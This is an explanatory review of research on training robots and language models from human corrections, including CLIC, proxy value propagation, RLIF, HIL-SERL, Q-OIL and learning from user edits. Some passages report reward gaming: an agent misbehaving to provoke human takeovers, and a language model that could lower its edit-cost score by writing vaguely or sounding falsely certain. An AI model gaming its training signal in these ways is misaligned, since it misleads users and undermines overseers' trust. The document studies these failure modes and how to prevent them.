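The four targets average 0.4, but the only action in all four sets is 0.5. The match is exact because the numbers are round, but in general each new set can narrow the range without contradicting the earlier ones.

A set can still exclude the best action. Suppose the best action is 0.5 and the person says "more" at 0.45. The target is then 0.65, and the set starts at 0.55. To reduce this risk, CLIC has a parameter m that sets how far the boundary lies along the step from the original action to the target. The table uses m = 0.5, which puts the boundary halfway. If m is lowered to 0.1, the set starts at 0.47 and includes 0.5.

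Robot actions usually have several dimensions. If a_o is the original action and a_c the corrected one, the basic set is

{ a : ‖a − a_o‖ ≥ ‖a − a_c‖ }

A single pair of better and worse actions allows every action on the corrected side of a flat boundary, which may be half of all possible actions and so gives the policy little guidance. CLIC generates extra pairs from the same correction and keeps only the actions that satisfy every pair. These actions form approximately a cone that opens in the direction the person indicated, with its tip a fraction m of the way from a_o to a_c. The designer chooses the cone's angle, and a wider cone allows for less accurate directions from the person.

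A takeover gives more information because the person chooses the full action. For takeovers, CLIC can use a ball centred on that action instead:

{ a : ‖a − a_c‖ ≤ (1 − m) ‖a_o − a_c‖ }

As m approaches 1, the ball shrinks to a single point and the method becomes ordinary behavior cloning. The ball is a poor choice when the correction gives only a direction, because it can exclude actions farther along that direction. For the step from 0 to 0.2 with m = 0.5, the ball covers 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves out 0.5.

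CLIC then trains the policy to choose actions in the set A:

L = −log π(a ∈ A | s)

where π(a ∈ A | s) is the total probability the policy gives to the set. Suppose the policy chooses 0 with probability 50%, 0.2 with 30% and 0.5 with 20%, and the person says "more" at 0. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. CLIC removes the unacceptable action and rescales the rest, so the policy trains towards 60% for 0.2 and 40% for 0.5. Cloning would train it towards 100% for 0.2. In practice, CLIC compares hundreds of sampled actions and gives the set a soft edge, so actions near the boundary count as partly acceptable.

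Li and colleagues prove that, for a single state with one connected range of best actions, the sets eventually narrow until they contain only best actions. The proof assumes that the policy keeps trying actions from the remaining range, that the person has some chance of correcting any bad action, and that every set contains a best action. A real robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so in practice the method depends on the network generalising between similar states.

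### CLIC against cloning and COACH

The researchers tested CLIC on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can to a bin, and lifting an object with two arms. A scripted expert gave feedback every two steps if its action differed enough from the robot's. The energy-based policy in the table scores any action it is given, so it can favour several solutions at once. The diffusion policy can do this too, but it generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. The other policies predict a single action. All CLIC results in the table use cone-shaped sets.

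| Feedback | Method | Push T | Square nut | Can | Two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact takeovers | CLIC, energy-based policy | 93% | 93% | 98% | 97% |
| | Cloning, diffusion policy | 92% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| | HG-DAgger | 71% | 42% | 99% | 98% |
| Takeovers with random errors | CLIC, energy-based policy | 88% | 93% | 97% | 85% |
| | Cloning, diffusion policy | 89% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| | HG-DAgger | 60% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
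| Direction only | CLIC, energy-based policy | 85% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| | CLIC, single-action policy | 73% | 7% | 89% | 92% |
| | BD-COACH | 52% | 24% | 69% | 12% |
| | Cloning, diffusion policy | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sets have little advantage over cloning with an equally flexible policy when takeovers are exact, and they help most when the recorded action isn't quite right. The fairest comparison with COACH uses CLIC's single-action policy, since BD-COACH also predicts one action. This version of CLIC does better on three tasks but worse on the square nut, where CLIC's 94% success depends on the energy-based policy as well as the sets. The energy-based policy takes about 200 milliseconds per training step, compared with 13 for the single-action policy.

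The tests favoured CLIC in two ways. The expert corrected only actions more than 0.2 away from its own, and the step size was also 0.2, so it never gave the tiny corrections that can exclude the best action. The researchers also chose wider cones for the noisy feedback, knowing what the errors were like. They did test how the cone's angle affected success on the square-nut task. When directions were off by 45 degrees, success fell for cones narrower than 90 degrees, because these could miss the best action. With exact feedback, success fell for cones wider than 120 degrees.

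Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains an energy-based policy to prefer the person's action to the robot's. With exact takeovers, it succeeded in 44% of block-pushing trials and never on the other tasks. Comparing two actions does not prevent the policy from giving high probability to bad actions outside the comparison, and a flexible policy can do so in many ways.

A person used CLIC to teach a real seven-jointed robot arm to catch a ball swinging on a string. The motion was too fast to demonstrate, so the person gave directions for the arm and the gripper separately. After 74 minutes of training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time, and always within two attempts. In another test, the arm had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. On the hardest starting positions, CLIC succeeded in 80% of trials and a diffusion policy cloned from the same data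 succeeded in 30%, though there were only ten positions.

Like HG-DAgger, CLIC learns nothing from the steps the person left uncorrected. It also can't improve a robot that rarely makes mistakes, since only mistakes prompt corrections.

### Removing one person's corrections

A robot in a shared home may learn from several people, and one of them may later withdraw consent or turn out to have taught it something harmful. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, study whether the robot can then unlearn that person's corrections. They aim for the robot that would have resulted if the person had never taken part. Because they used simulations with scripted users, they could produce that robot by repeating the whole training process without that user.

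In one task, a robot carries an object through either a low or a high gap in a wall. In the other, a three-jointed arm places an object on a shelf. Three users, who prefer different gaps, arm positions, drop points and speeds, each have four sessions of ten attempts. After every session, the robot trains on a mix of the new corrections, earlier corrections from a replay buffer and its original demonstrations.

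Some users take over completely, as in HG-DAgger. Others only nudge the robot, which carries out and records a blend of its own action and theirs:

a = (1 − α) a_robot + α a_user

where α is the strength of the correction. At α = 1 this is a takeover.

Suppose −1 means steering towards the low gap and +1 towards the high one. The robot originally steered straight ahead, at 0, but user A taught it to steer at −1. User B wants +1 and nudges it with a strength of 0.3. The robot records 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4 as B's correction. If A had never taken part, it would have recorded 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = +0.3. Deleting all of A's corrections doesn't remove A's influence on this record, because the −0.4 is stored under B's name. If B had taken over completely, the robot would have recorded +1 whether or not A had taken part.

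Pathak and Krishna compared two main ways of removing a user's influence from a policy. The first retrains in a single pass on everything except that user's corrections. The second returns to the policy saved just before the user's first session and repeats everyone else's sessions in their original order. Since training is partly random, they compared each result with the variation from changing only the random seed.

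With takeovers, repeating the sessions in order produced a robot as close to the goal as this randomness allowed, on both tasks. Retraining in one pass did not get as close. On the delivery task, it left the robot 1.30 times the random difference away from the goal. This figure was the same when every user corrected the original robot, so that no user could be influenced by the others. The gap arose because retraining in one pass loses the order of training, which normally gives the latest sessions the most influence. An operator therefore needs a log of the order and random seeds of the updates as well as the corrections.

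Repeating the sessions in order didn't reach the goal with nudges of strength 0.2 to 0.6 either. At strength 0.3, the distance was 1.50 times the random difference on the delivery task and 1.69 times on the arm task. At strengths from 0.2 to 0.45, the robot also kept more of the removed user's habits than it should have.

An operator could try to repair B's record by adding the logged nudge to the action of a robot trained without A. In the example, the nudge moved the action from −1 to −0.4, a change of 0.6, so the repaired correction would be 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. The correct value is 0.3, because B would have nudged less if the robot had been closer to what B wanted. When tested, this repair did worse than leaving the records unchanged. Even rebuilding the corrections from the users' true preferences left the robot's actions about as far from the goal as before, although the robot kept fewer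 of the removed user's habits. The removed user had also changed which situations the other users saw, and the logs don't contain the corrections those users would have given in other situations.

The effects are small. Before any removal, the robot's distance from the goal was only 1.0 to 1.75 times the random difference. Real people are also less consistent than scripted ones, and may mix nudges with takeovers.

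An operator could also leave the robot as it is and let the remaining users correct it. In one test on the delivery task, a harmful user had taught the robot to use a gap that everyone else disliked. Before further training, the robot used that gap 66 percentage points more often than it would have without the harmful user. Eight more rounds with the other users reduced the difference to 10 points. It barely fell after the fourth round because the robot was still training on the harmful user's corrections from the replay buffer. When the researchers deleted those corrections and changed nothing else, the difference fell to 1 point.

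## Combining corrections with reinforcement learning

A policy cloned from corrections can't get much better than the person who gave them. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because a robot rewarded for inserting a peg into a hole earns more for any quicker or more reliable method it finds. But a robot that starts with random movements may practise for a long time before its first success, and until then every reward is zero. An engineer can add rewards for partial progress, such as closeness to the hole, but the robot might then press the peg against the rim and stay there.

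Most methods that combine corrections with rewards use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of an action from single recorded steps. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If inserting the peg earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the final action has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The value of success spreads backwards in this way through everything the robot has recorded. The update works the same whether the robot or the person chose the action, so steps from a takeover can go into the same replay buffer as the robot's own. The designer still has to decide how a correction should change the values.

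### Scoring the person's action

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent learned nothing useful when it was given a reward of +1 for every step the person controlled. The agent earned rewards only while the person was in control, so it misbehaved to make them take over. A reward of −1 for the agent's rejected actions can't offset this, because nobody carried those actions out and the log has no next state for the TD update.

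Their method, which dates from 2023, sets values directly instead of rewards. During a takeover, the system records the person's action a_h and the action a_n that the agent would have taken. The loss is

L = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)² + (Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

The first two terms apply only during takeovers. They pull the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the agent's action towards −1. The third term is the TD update without a reward, and it applies to every step, including those the agent took by itself.

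Suppose a car drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes over to steer left. Steering left gets a value near 1 and going straight a value near −1. If γ is 0.9, the step just before the takeover gets a value of about 0.9, because it led to a state with a good action available. The agent no longer benefits from provoking takeovers, as it did with rewards, because the labels don't add up over time. But the drift that made the takeover necessary isn't penalised either.

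Takeovers become rarer as the agent improves, so Peng and colleagues draw half of every training batch from them. Without this, the agent sometimes lost the ability to pull away at the start of a drive, a manoeuvre that takes only a few steps. They also removed random noise from the agent's actions, because people found a jittery car tiring to supervise. In the driving simulator CARLA, cars trained with the full method reached their destination in 73% of tests. The success rate fell to 33% without the balanced batches and to 20% with the random noise left in.

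A second simulator, MetaDrive, has heavy traffic and separate roads for testing. People supervised the car with a keyboard.

| Method | Steps under human control | Total training steps | Success on test roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the simulator's reward (TD3) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 70% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
| Mandlekar and colleagues' weighted imitation | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
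| Proxy value propagation without the TD term | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22% |
| Proxy value propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |

The large drop without the TD term shows how much the agent learns from steps that nobody corrected. Training caused 77 crashes, compared with about 1,740 for TD3. With the simulator's reward added, success was lower, at 76%.

Human drivers succeeded in 97% of drives, so the agent didn't beat its teachers, although its average return was about the same. The labels don't help it outperform them, since every human action gets +1, even a clumsy one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor corrections damage learning. They recruited five students with driving licences and video-game experience, and repeated the competing human-supervised methods fewer times than the reward-based ones.

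### Penalising the need to step in

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* for learning from a person's decision to intervene. They give the example of a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right to intervene, but braking that late is a poor example to imitate. Their method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning to all the data, including the person's actions.

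Suppose the car gets so close to a barrier that nothing it does in the last three steps can stop the driver from braking. If γ is 0.9, these steps have values of −0.81, −0.9 and −1. One step earlier, the car can still choose between driving on, with a value of about −0.73, and steering away, with a value of 0. The car learns to steer away even if the driver never demonstrated this.

The learned policy can therefore outperform the person if they are better at judging the robot than at controlling it. Luo and colleagues state this as a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one:

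shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the person's own behaviour, and V_ref is the value of the standard they judge the robot by. The person intervenes when the robot's action is worse than theirs by more than δ, and ε measures how often the learned policy differs from their behaviour or their standard. The corresponding bound for DAgger has V* − V_exp in place of the minimum.

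If the best driver scores 100 and the supervisor drives at 60 but judges by a standard of 90, the first term is 10 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger. These are limits on the worst case, so they don't guarantee that RLIF will do better on a given task. The analysis also assumes that people would never object to their own way of acting.

The researchers tested this with simulated supervisors of varying skill, each using a separate value function to decide when to step in. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

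| Task | Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand | about 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| One-legged hopping | about 110 | 80 | 109 | 94 |
| | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

RLIF learned to hop and walk well from supervisors who could barely do either. But these supervisors were much better judges of the robot's actions than a typical beginner, and results worsened when the researchers gave them less accurate value functions. RLIF still scored 75 on the hopping task when interventions were random, and so unrelated to the quality of the robot's actions. The timing of interventions therefore can't explain all of its success there.

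A person also used RLIF to train a real robot arm on two tasks. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in 100% of tests. It unfolded a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

The reward contains nothing about the task itself, so a robot that stands still gets the maximum score of 0 if the supervisor doesn't intervene. The supervisor therefore has to intervene when the robot is idle as well as when it makes a mistake.

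### Keeping an imperfect reward in check

ICoPro, Jiang and colleagues' method for learning from imperfect corrective actions and proxy rewards, keeps the engineer's rough reward and uses human corrections to limit the damage from its flaws. The person can review short recorded segments instead of supervising live, and in each segment they can pick a state and name a better action. In the experiments, these labels covered at most 1% of the agent's steps.

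The method applies a margin loss to each label:

L_margin = max [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a)] − Q(s, a_L)

Here a_L is the person's action, and the maximum is over all actions a. The term ℓ(a) is 0 for the person's action and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose a car's estimated values are 1.2 for overtaking, 1.0 for staying in lane and 0.9 for braking, but the person says it should brake. With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8. It falls to zero once the value of braking is at least 0.5 above each of the others. Unlike proxy value propagation, which would pull the value of braking towards 1, the margin loss constrains only the differences between the actions' values, so the reward can still determine their overall level.

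Training repeats three phases. First, the agent collects experience and the person labels some of it. Next, the agent trains on the margin loss alone until it chooses the labelled actions often enough. It then trains on the combined loss

L = L₁ + Lₙ + (1 − w) · L_margin(labels) + w · L_margin(pseudo-labels)

L₁ is the ordinary TD loss with the rough reward. Lₙ adds up rewards over several steps before using the value estimate, which helps the labels affect earlier states sooner. The weight w controls how much the pseudo-labels count. These cover states that nobody labelled. For each of these states, the method takes the action with the highest value according to an older copy of the network and treats it as if a person had named it. This keeps the policy close to what it has just learned from people, but also preserves any mistakes in the copy until the next update.

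#### Flawed rewards

The researchers first tried ICoPro on a simulated highway with several flawed rewards. One gave 2 points for high speed and took away only 1 for a crash, while another only penalised crashes. With 1,500 labels from a simulated labeller, ICoPro came close to the labeller's performance across the rewards. Reinforcement learning from the rewards alone was unstable and often settled on poor driving. Removing the pseudo-labels made little difference on this task.

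They mattered more in Atari games, where the rough reward recorded only whether the score went up or down, so a gain of 10 points counted as much as a gain of 1,000. The table shows average game scores with the larger of two label budgets.

| Game | Simulated labeller | Rough reward only | HG-DAgger | ICoPro without pseudo-labels | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,214 | 1,275 |
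| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 48 | 62 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,207 | 3,874 | 4,818 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 17,805 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 2,580 | 3,188 |

Seaquest was the only one of the seven harder games in which ICoPro had a higher average score than the labeller. Combining corrections with the rough reward usually worked better than using either alone. But in Hero, with the smaller label budget, ICoPro scored 17,863, while the agent using only the rough reward scored 19,414.

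An adapted version of proxy value propagation scored only 8 in Boxing and 636 in Seaquest. Jiang and colleagues attribute these weak results to the method's fixed values of +1 and −1, which don't adapt to different rewards. The test conditions were also very different from those the method was designed for, in which a person takes over live and may control a third of all steps.

#### Flawed corrections

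To simulate careless labellers, the researchers replaced some of the corrective actions with random ones. ICoPro still performed well when up to about 25% were random, and at 50% it could do significantly better than the labeller. It also did better than the labellers in most tests where they were just weaker players. These labellers had an unrealistic advantage, though, because they picked the state in each segment where, by their own value estimates, a correction would help most. A person reviewing a recording might pick a less important moment.

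In a small test with real people, a car trained with 500 labels and the crash-only reward overtook at high speed, which training on the reward alone had never achieved. It crashed in 22% of episodes, still a high rate but well below the 41% for a policy cloned from the same labels.

### Corrections as practice data for real robots

The person's actions can also go into the replay buffer without any special score. If they lead to success, the TD update raises their values, and if the robot later finds better actions, those get higher values still. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that works this way.

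A person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, while an operator with a SpaceMouse (a handheld controller) takes over when it needs help. A trained image classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. This reward is simple to define but hard to reach by chance, so the person's help matters most early on. Discounting encourages the robot to work faster than the person. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, success 100 steps away is worth 0.37, and success 50 steps away is worth 0.61.

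The tasks included knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, flipping an object in a pan, fitting a timing belt with two arms, and assembling parts of a computer and an IKEA shelf. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on each task, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, their success rate was about double that of imitation methods trained on the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. Since both approaches used human data, this comparison measures what reinforcement learning adds, but not how much of the success came from corrections. Luo and colleagues call the corrections crucial, especially for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch.

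Researchers still use HIL-SERL as a baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, compares a newer method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, from precision assembly to handling deformable objects.

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead starts with a large vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe the company's method, RECAP. The company first trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. It then repeats a cycle for each new task:

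1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. They can also take over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function learns from all the data to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The system uses these predictions to work out whether each action brought success closer than expected, and trains the policy with this information as an extra input.

The third step depends on an action's advantage, which is the reward over the next few steps plus the change in value. Suppose the value is minus the number of steps left, divided by a maximum of 500. With 250 steps left, the value is −0.5. If the robot then acts for 50 steps, for a reward of −0.1, and has 150 left, the value is −0.3. The advantage is −0.1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = +0.1, so the robot made better progress than expected. If it instead drops something and has 300 steps left after those 50, the advantage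 is −0.1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.2.

The policy learns from both good and bad actions, each marked by an indicator as good or bad. When the robot works by itself, the system sets the indicator to "good" so that the policy produces good actions. This avoids the need for action probabilities, which standard reinforcement learning updates require and models of this type can't easily provide. It also lets the policy learn from failed attempts without copying them.

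On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Both robots had learned from their own practice as well as from people, so these results can't be credited to corrections alone.

### Letting the person's influence fade

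All these methods depend on how good real corrections are. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking eight people experienced in controlling robots to supervise three simulated tasks. It scored each human action by estimating how many steps the robot would then need to finish the task and dividing this by the number it would need after the best action, so a score of 1 is perfect. Full demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16.

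During 30% of the recorded stretches of human control, the robot moved further from success. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Labelling every human action +1 and every rejected action −1 would therefore often rank the worse action higher. These figures rely on a value function learned by reinforcement learning, because the true quality of an action can't be observed directly. The value function may undervalue workable alternatives, such as grasping an object from the other side.

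Q-OIL uses interventions only as hints about what to try. It adds a small bonus b to the reward on steps that the person controls. A plain bonus would again encourage agents to provoke takeovers. Suppose finishing the task earns 1, b is 0.025, γ is 0.99 and a takeover lasts 20 steps. The bonuses are then worth about 0.45 at the step before the takeover, so the mistake that caused the takeover looks nearly half as good as finishing the task.

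To prevent this, Q-OIL trains two value functions:

- The task critic moves towards r + γQ_task(s′, a′), which contains no bonus.
- The optimistic critic moves towards r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′), with b included only during interventions.

The policy learns from the optimistic critic, but that critic's estimate of future reward always comes from the task critic. The bonus therefore raises the estimated value of the person's action but not of the mistake before it. In simulation, the success rate stayed stable when the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew.

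The influence of the bonus fades because training draws past steps at random, and interventions make up a shrinking share of them. If the person controls 2,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none of the next 10,000, the share drops from 20% to 10%. The share falls slowly if the person keeps having to help. Q-OIL also includes a small cloning term for the person's actions, whose weight stays fixed.

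Four people then trained robots on two simulated tasks with six methods. Q-OIL learned best and needed the fewest interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. RLIF may have failed partly because people tended to intervene after progress had stalled for a while, so the last step before an intervention was often no worse than the ones before it. HIL-SERL needed more practice than the limits allowed, but it may still be able to learn such tasks.

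One person supervised three tasks on a real robot arm, and Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained policy for two arms and compared it with the same kind of training without the bonus.

| Task | Result | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Success in 30 trials | 0% | 50% |
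| | Training time under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Success in 10 trials | 30% | 70% |
| | Training time under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The advantage depends on the quality of the corrections. When simulated supervisors made perfect corrections, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive.

### Using corrections to narrow the robot's practice

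*When, Where, and What to Correct*, which extracts a few main directions of movement from corrections, also keeps the person's actions out of the replay buffer. Its method, ARC, leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a small adjustment when needed:

a = a_base + g · r

Here a_base is the original action, r is the adjustment to the arm's seven joints, and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1. When g is 0, the robot takes the original action. This design suits a policy that handles most of a task well but fails at one delicate step, such as lining up a marker with a narrow groove.

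A person first supervises about 8 to 10 attempts per task, nudging the robot when necessary. The gate learns to recognise the five states recorded just before each correction, because the robot has to detect trouble when no one is already helping. A gate trained on states recorded during corrections never opened in ten unsupervised attempts, whereas the gate trained on the earlier states opened in all ten.

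For marker insertion, the gate identified 17 of the 36 moments when a correction began in attempts held out from its training. It was open only 8.5% of the time during the robot's own practice on this task.

On each task, two or three directions of joint movement accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. The robot practises only in these directions and only while the gate is open. Reinforcement learning with a task reward then determines the size and sign of each adjustment.

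The researchers compared ARC with the original policy and with a network that copied the person's adjustments and used the same gate as ARC. The table shows successes in 12 trials on a real robot.

| Task | Original policy | Copying the person's adjustments | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

After two rounds of practice with ARC, average success rose from 33% to 75%. On tray stacking, copying did worse than leaving the policy unchanged. The marker result is less convincing, since ARC succeeded only two more times than copying did.

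ARC's advantage may come partly from being restricted to a few directions of movement, since the copying network could move all seven joints freely. The researchers also trained a copying network with the same restriction, but compared only its adjustments with ARC's, not its success rate. On the marker task, this second network's typical adjustment was 0.52 degrees at the joint that moved most, compared with 0.14 degrees for ARC. The two networks agreed on the sign of the main adjustment in only 38% of the states where it was large enough to matter.

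## User edits to text and code as corrections to language models

Supervising a robot takes time that people could spend on something else, but people who use a language model to write emails or code correct its drafts anyway because they need the result. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study how to train a model on logs of such edits. Each entry contains a context x (a request and any surrounding document), the model's draft y and the user's version y′. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the context is the state, and the draft is the action.

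### Three training signals from one edit

Suppose the model drafts "Thank you so much for sending the report last week", and the user changes it to "Thanks for sending the report". This edit provides a text to imitate, a comparison between two texts, and a measure of how much work the draft caused the user.

Imitation is behaviour cloning applied to text, usually called supervised fine-tuning. It minimises

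L_imitate = −average of log π(y′ | x)

where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model gives to the user's version. The rejected draft doesn't appear in this loss.

For the comparison, Misra and colleagues use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry model directly to the language model and needs no separate reward model:

L_prefer = −average of log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

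Here π_ref is the model before training. A text's reward is the change in its log-probability during training, and a larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref. If β is 0.5, doubling the probability of the user's version and halving that of the draft raises the modelled chance that the user prefers their own version from 50% to 67%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

The third signal is the edit cost. Misra and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. In the example it is 6, because the user replaces "Thank" with "Thanks" and deletes five other words. Dividing by the ten words of the draft gives 0.6. A cost model f learns to predict the cost c of a draft by minimising

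average of (f(x, y) − c)²

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy whose own drafts have the lowest average value of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where the second term penalises moving away from the original model. Predicted costs are unreliable for drafts unlike any in the log. For their analysis, Misra and colleagues therefore replace f with the highest cost that any model consistent with the log would predict. They didn't test this method because it is difficult to implement.

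Edit cost also measures the size of a change, not its importance. Deleting "not" from a sentence adds 1 to the edit cost and may reverse the meaning, while turning three paragraphs into bullet points can add hundreds. In code, renaming a variable that appears 20 times adds 20, while fixing a loop that runs once too often may add 1. A model trained to minimise edit cost therefore gains more by matching a user's formatting than by getting a fact right. It could also lower the cost by writing vaguely, which leaves the user little to correct, or by sounding so certain that the user doesn't check. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits such changes, but it limits improvements in the same way.

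### When the user changes nothing

An unedited draft may be exactly what the user wanted, or the user may have sent it without reading it or abandoned it. In all three cases the log records y′ equal to y, but the effect of that entry depends on which of the three signals is used. Imitation trains the model to write the draft again. In the comparison, the two terms cancel, so the loss for that entry stays at 0.69 and the entry has no effect on training. The edit cost is 0, the best possible score.

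Suppose the average edit distance for a type of draft is 0.8 among users who read it, but 30% of users send it unread. The logged average is then 0.56, because unread drafts count as having no edits. If users are more likely to send long drafts unread than short ones, training to minimise edit distance will favour long drafts. Training on comparisons between drafts and their edited versions avoids this error because it leaves out unedited drafts, but that also excludes every draft a user read and approved without changes.

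Other traces of behaviour might help to distinguish approval from inattention. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers using a language model and used webcams to estimate where they were looking, producing a dataset that covers 1,336 questions. A reward model that used these traces predicted people's preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for one that used only the text. The gain is modest, and predicting a preference isn't the same as detecting whether someone read a draft. Few people would accept being filmed while they write email, but a writing tool could still record how long a draft was on screen and whether the user scrolled to the end.

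### Why partial edits limit imitation

Misra and colleagues' theory compares the trained model with an ideal one, defined by

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / β)

where c(x, y) is the expected edit cost of the draft. The ideal model favours drafts that the original model might plausibly write and that users change little. This definition carries over the weakness of edit cost, because a bland or misleading draft that users leave alone counts as close to ideal.

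The theory makes two assumptions about users. The first is a balance condition. For example, if the ideal model is three times as likely to write text B as text A, users turn A into B three times as often as they turn B into A. The second is that, for any draft, the user has a probability of at least γ of replacing it with the ideal model's most likely response.

The distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. It is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never write the same thing. Under the two assumptions,

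distance after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

If γ is 0.3 and the model starts at a distance of 0.8 from the ideal, the edited texts are at a distance of at most 0.56.

The proof starts from the ideal model. Under the balance condition, editing this model's drafts leaves their distribution unchanged because changes in opposite directions cancel out. We can therefore compare the current model's edited drafts with the ideal model's edited drafts. In at least 30% of cases, the user writes the same response whichever model supplied the draft, so any difference between the models can remain after editing only in the other 70%.

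A model that perfectly imitates the edited texts reproduces their distribution, including the faults users left uncorrected, so it may remain 0.56 away from the ideal however many edits the log contains. If users usually fix only one fault and γ is 0.05, the limit is 0.76, which is hardly better than the starting point.

Collecting more edits of the same drafts doesn't lower the limit. It falls when the developer deploys the trained model, collects edits of its new drafts and trains again, from 0.56 to 0.39 and then to 0.27. Misra and colleagues prove that repeating this with growing batches brings the average shortfall towards zero. The procedure resembles DAgger, which also collects the person's input on situations that the latest policy creates.

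The second assumption is hard to satisfy for long texts. There may be thousands of equally good versions of a two-page report, so a user will almost never produce one particular version. With γ at 0.001, a distance of 0.8 falls only to 0.7992, even if every edit improves the text. The bound explains why partial edits limit imitation, but it can't be used to predict how well imitation will work on a real document.

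### Why preference training depends on coverage

Partial edits harm preference training less because it doesn't treat the user's version as the right answer. The log may show a user changing the model's text A to B, or changing the model's text B to A. Under the balance condition, the relative frequency of these two edits depends only on the difference between the expected edit costs of A and B. This is the Bradley-Terry model with edit cost as a negative reward. A user who fixes one fault at a time still provides valid comparisons, and with enough of them the trained model can get arbitrarily close to the ideal.

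How many edits are enough depends on which texts the log covers. Suppose all the drafts are emails of about 100 words, and users cut them to 60. A model could fit every one of these comparisons by preferring shorter text, and then answer every email with two words, because the log has no examples of users rejecting text that is too short. Training the model to imitate the edited emails would avoid this problem, because those emails are about 60 words long.

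Misra and colleagues measure coverage by comparing a model's errors on texts it would write itself with its errors on the logged pairs. Preference training needs more data when this difference is larger. Restricting training to models close to π_ref keeps the difference small, because such models write texts similar to the logged drafts.

Learning from edit cost requires that the original model sometimes write drafts like the ideal model's, and that the relation between a draft and its edit cost be simple enough to learn. When both conditions hold, and the other two methods face partial edits and poor coverage, learning from edit cost needs the least data in theory.

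### Experiments with strong and weak editors

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write summaries and emails. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. Each task had four types of source document, and each type had its own list of preferences, such as brief bullet points for one and questions and answers for another. The writing model wasn't told the document's type or the preferences, so it had to learn both from the edits.

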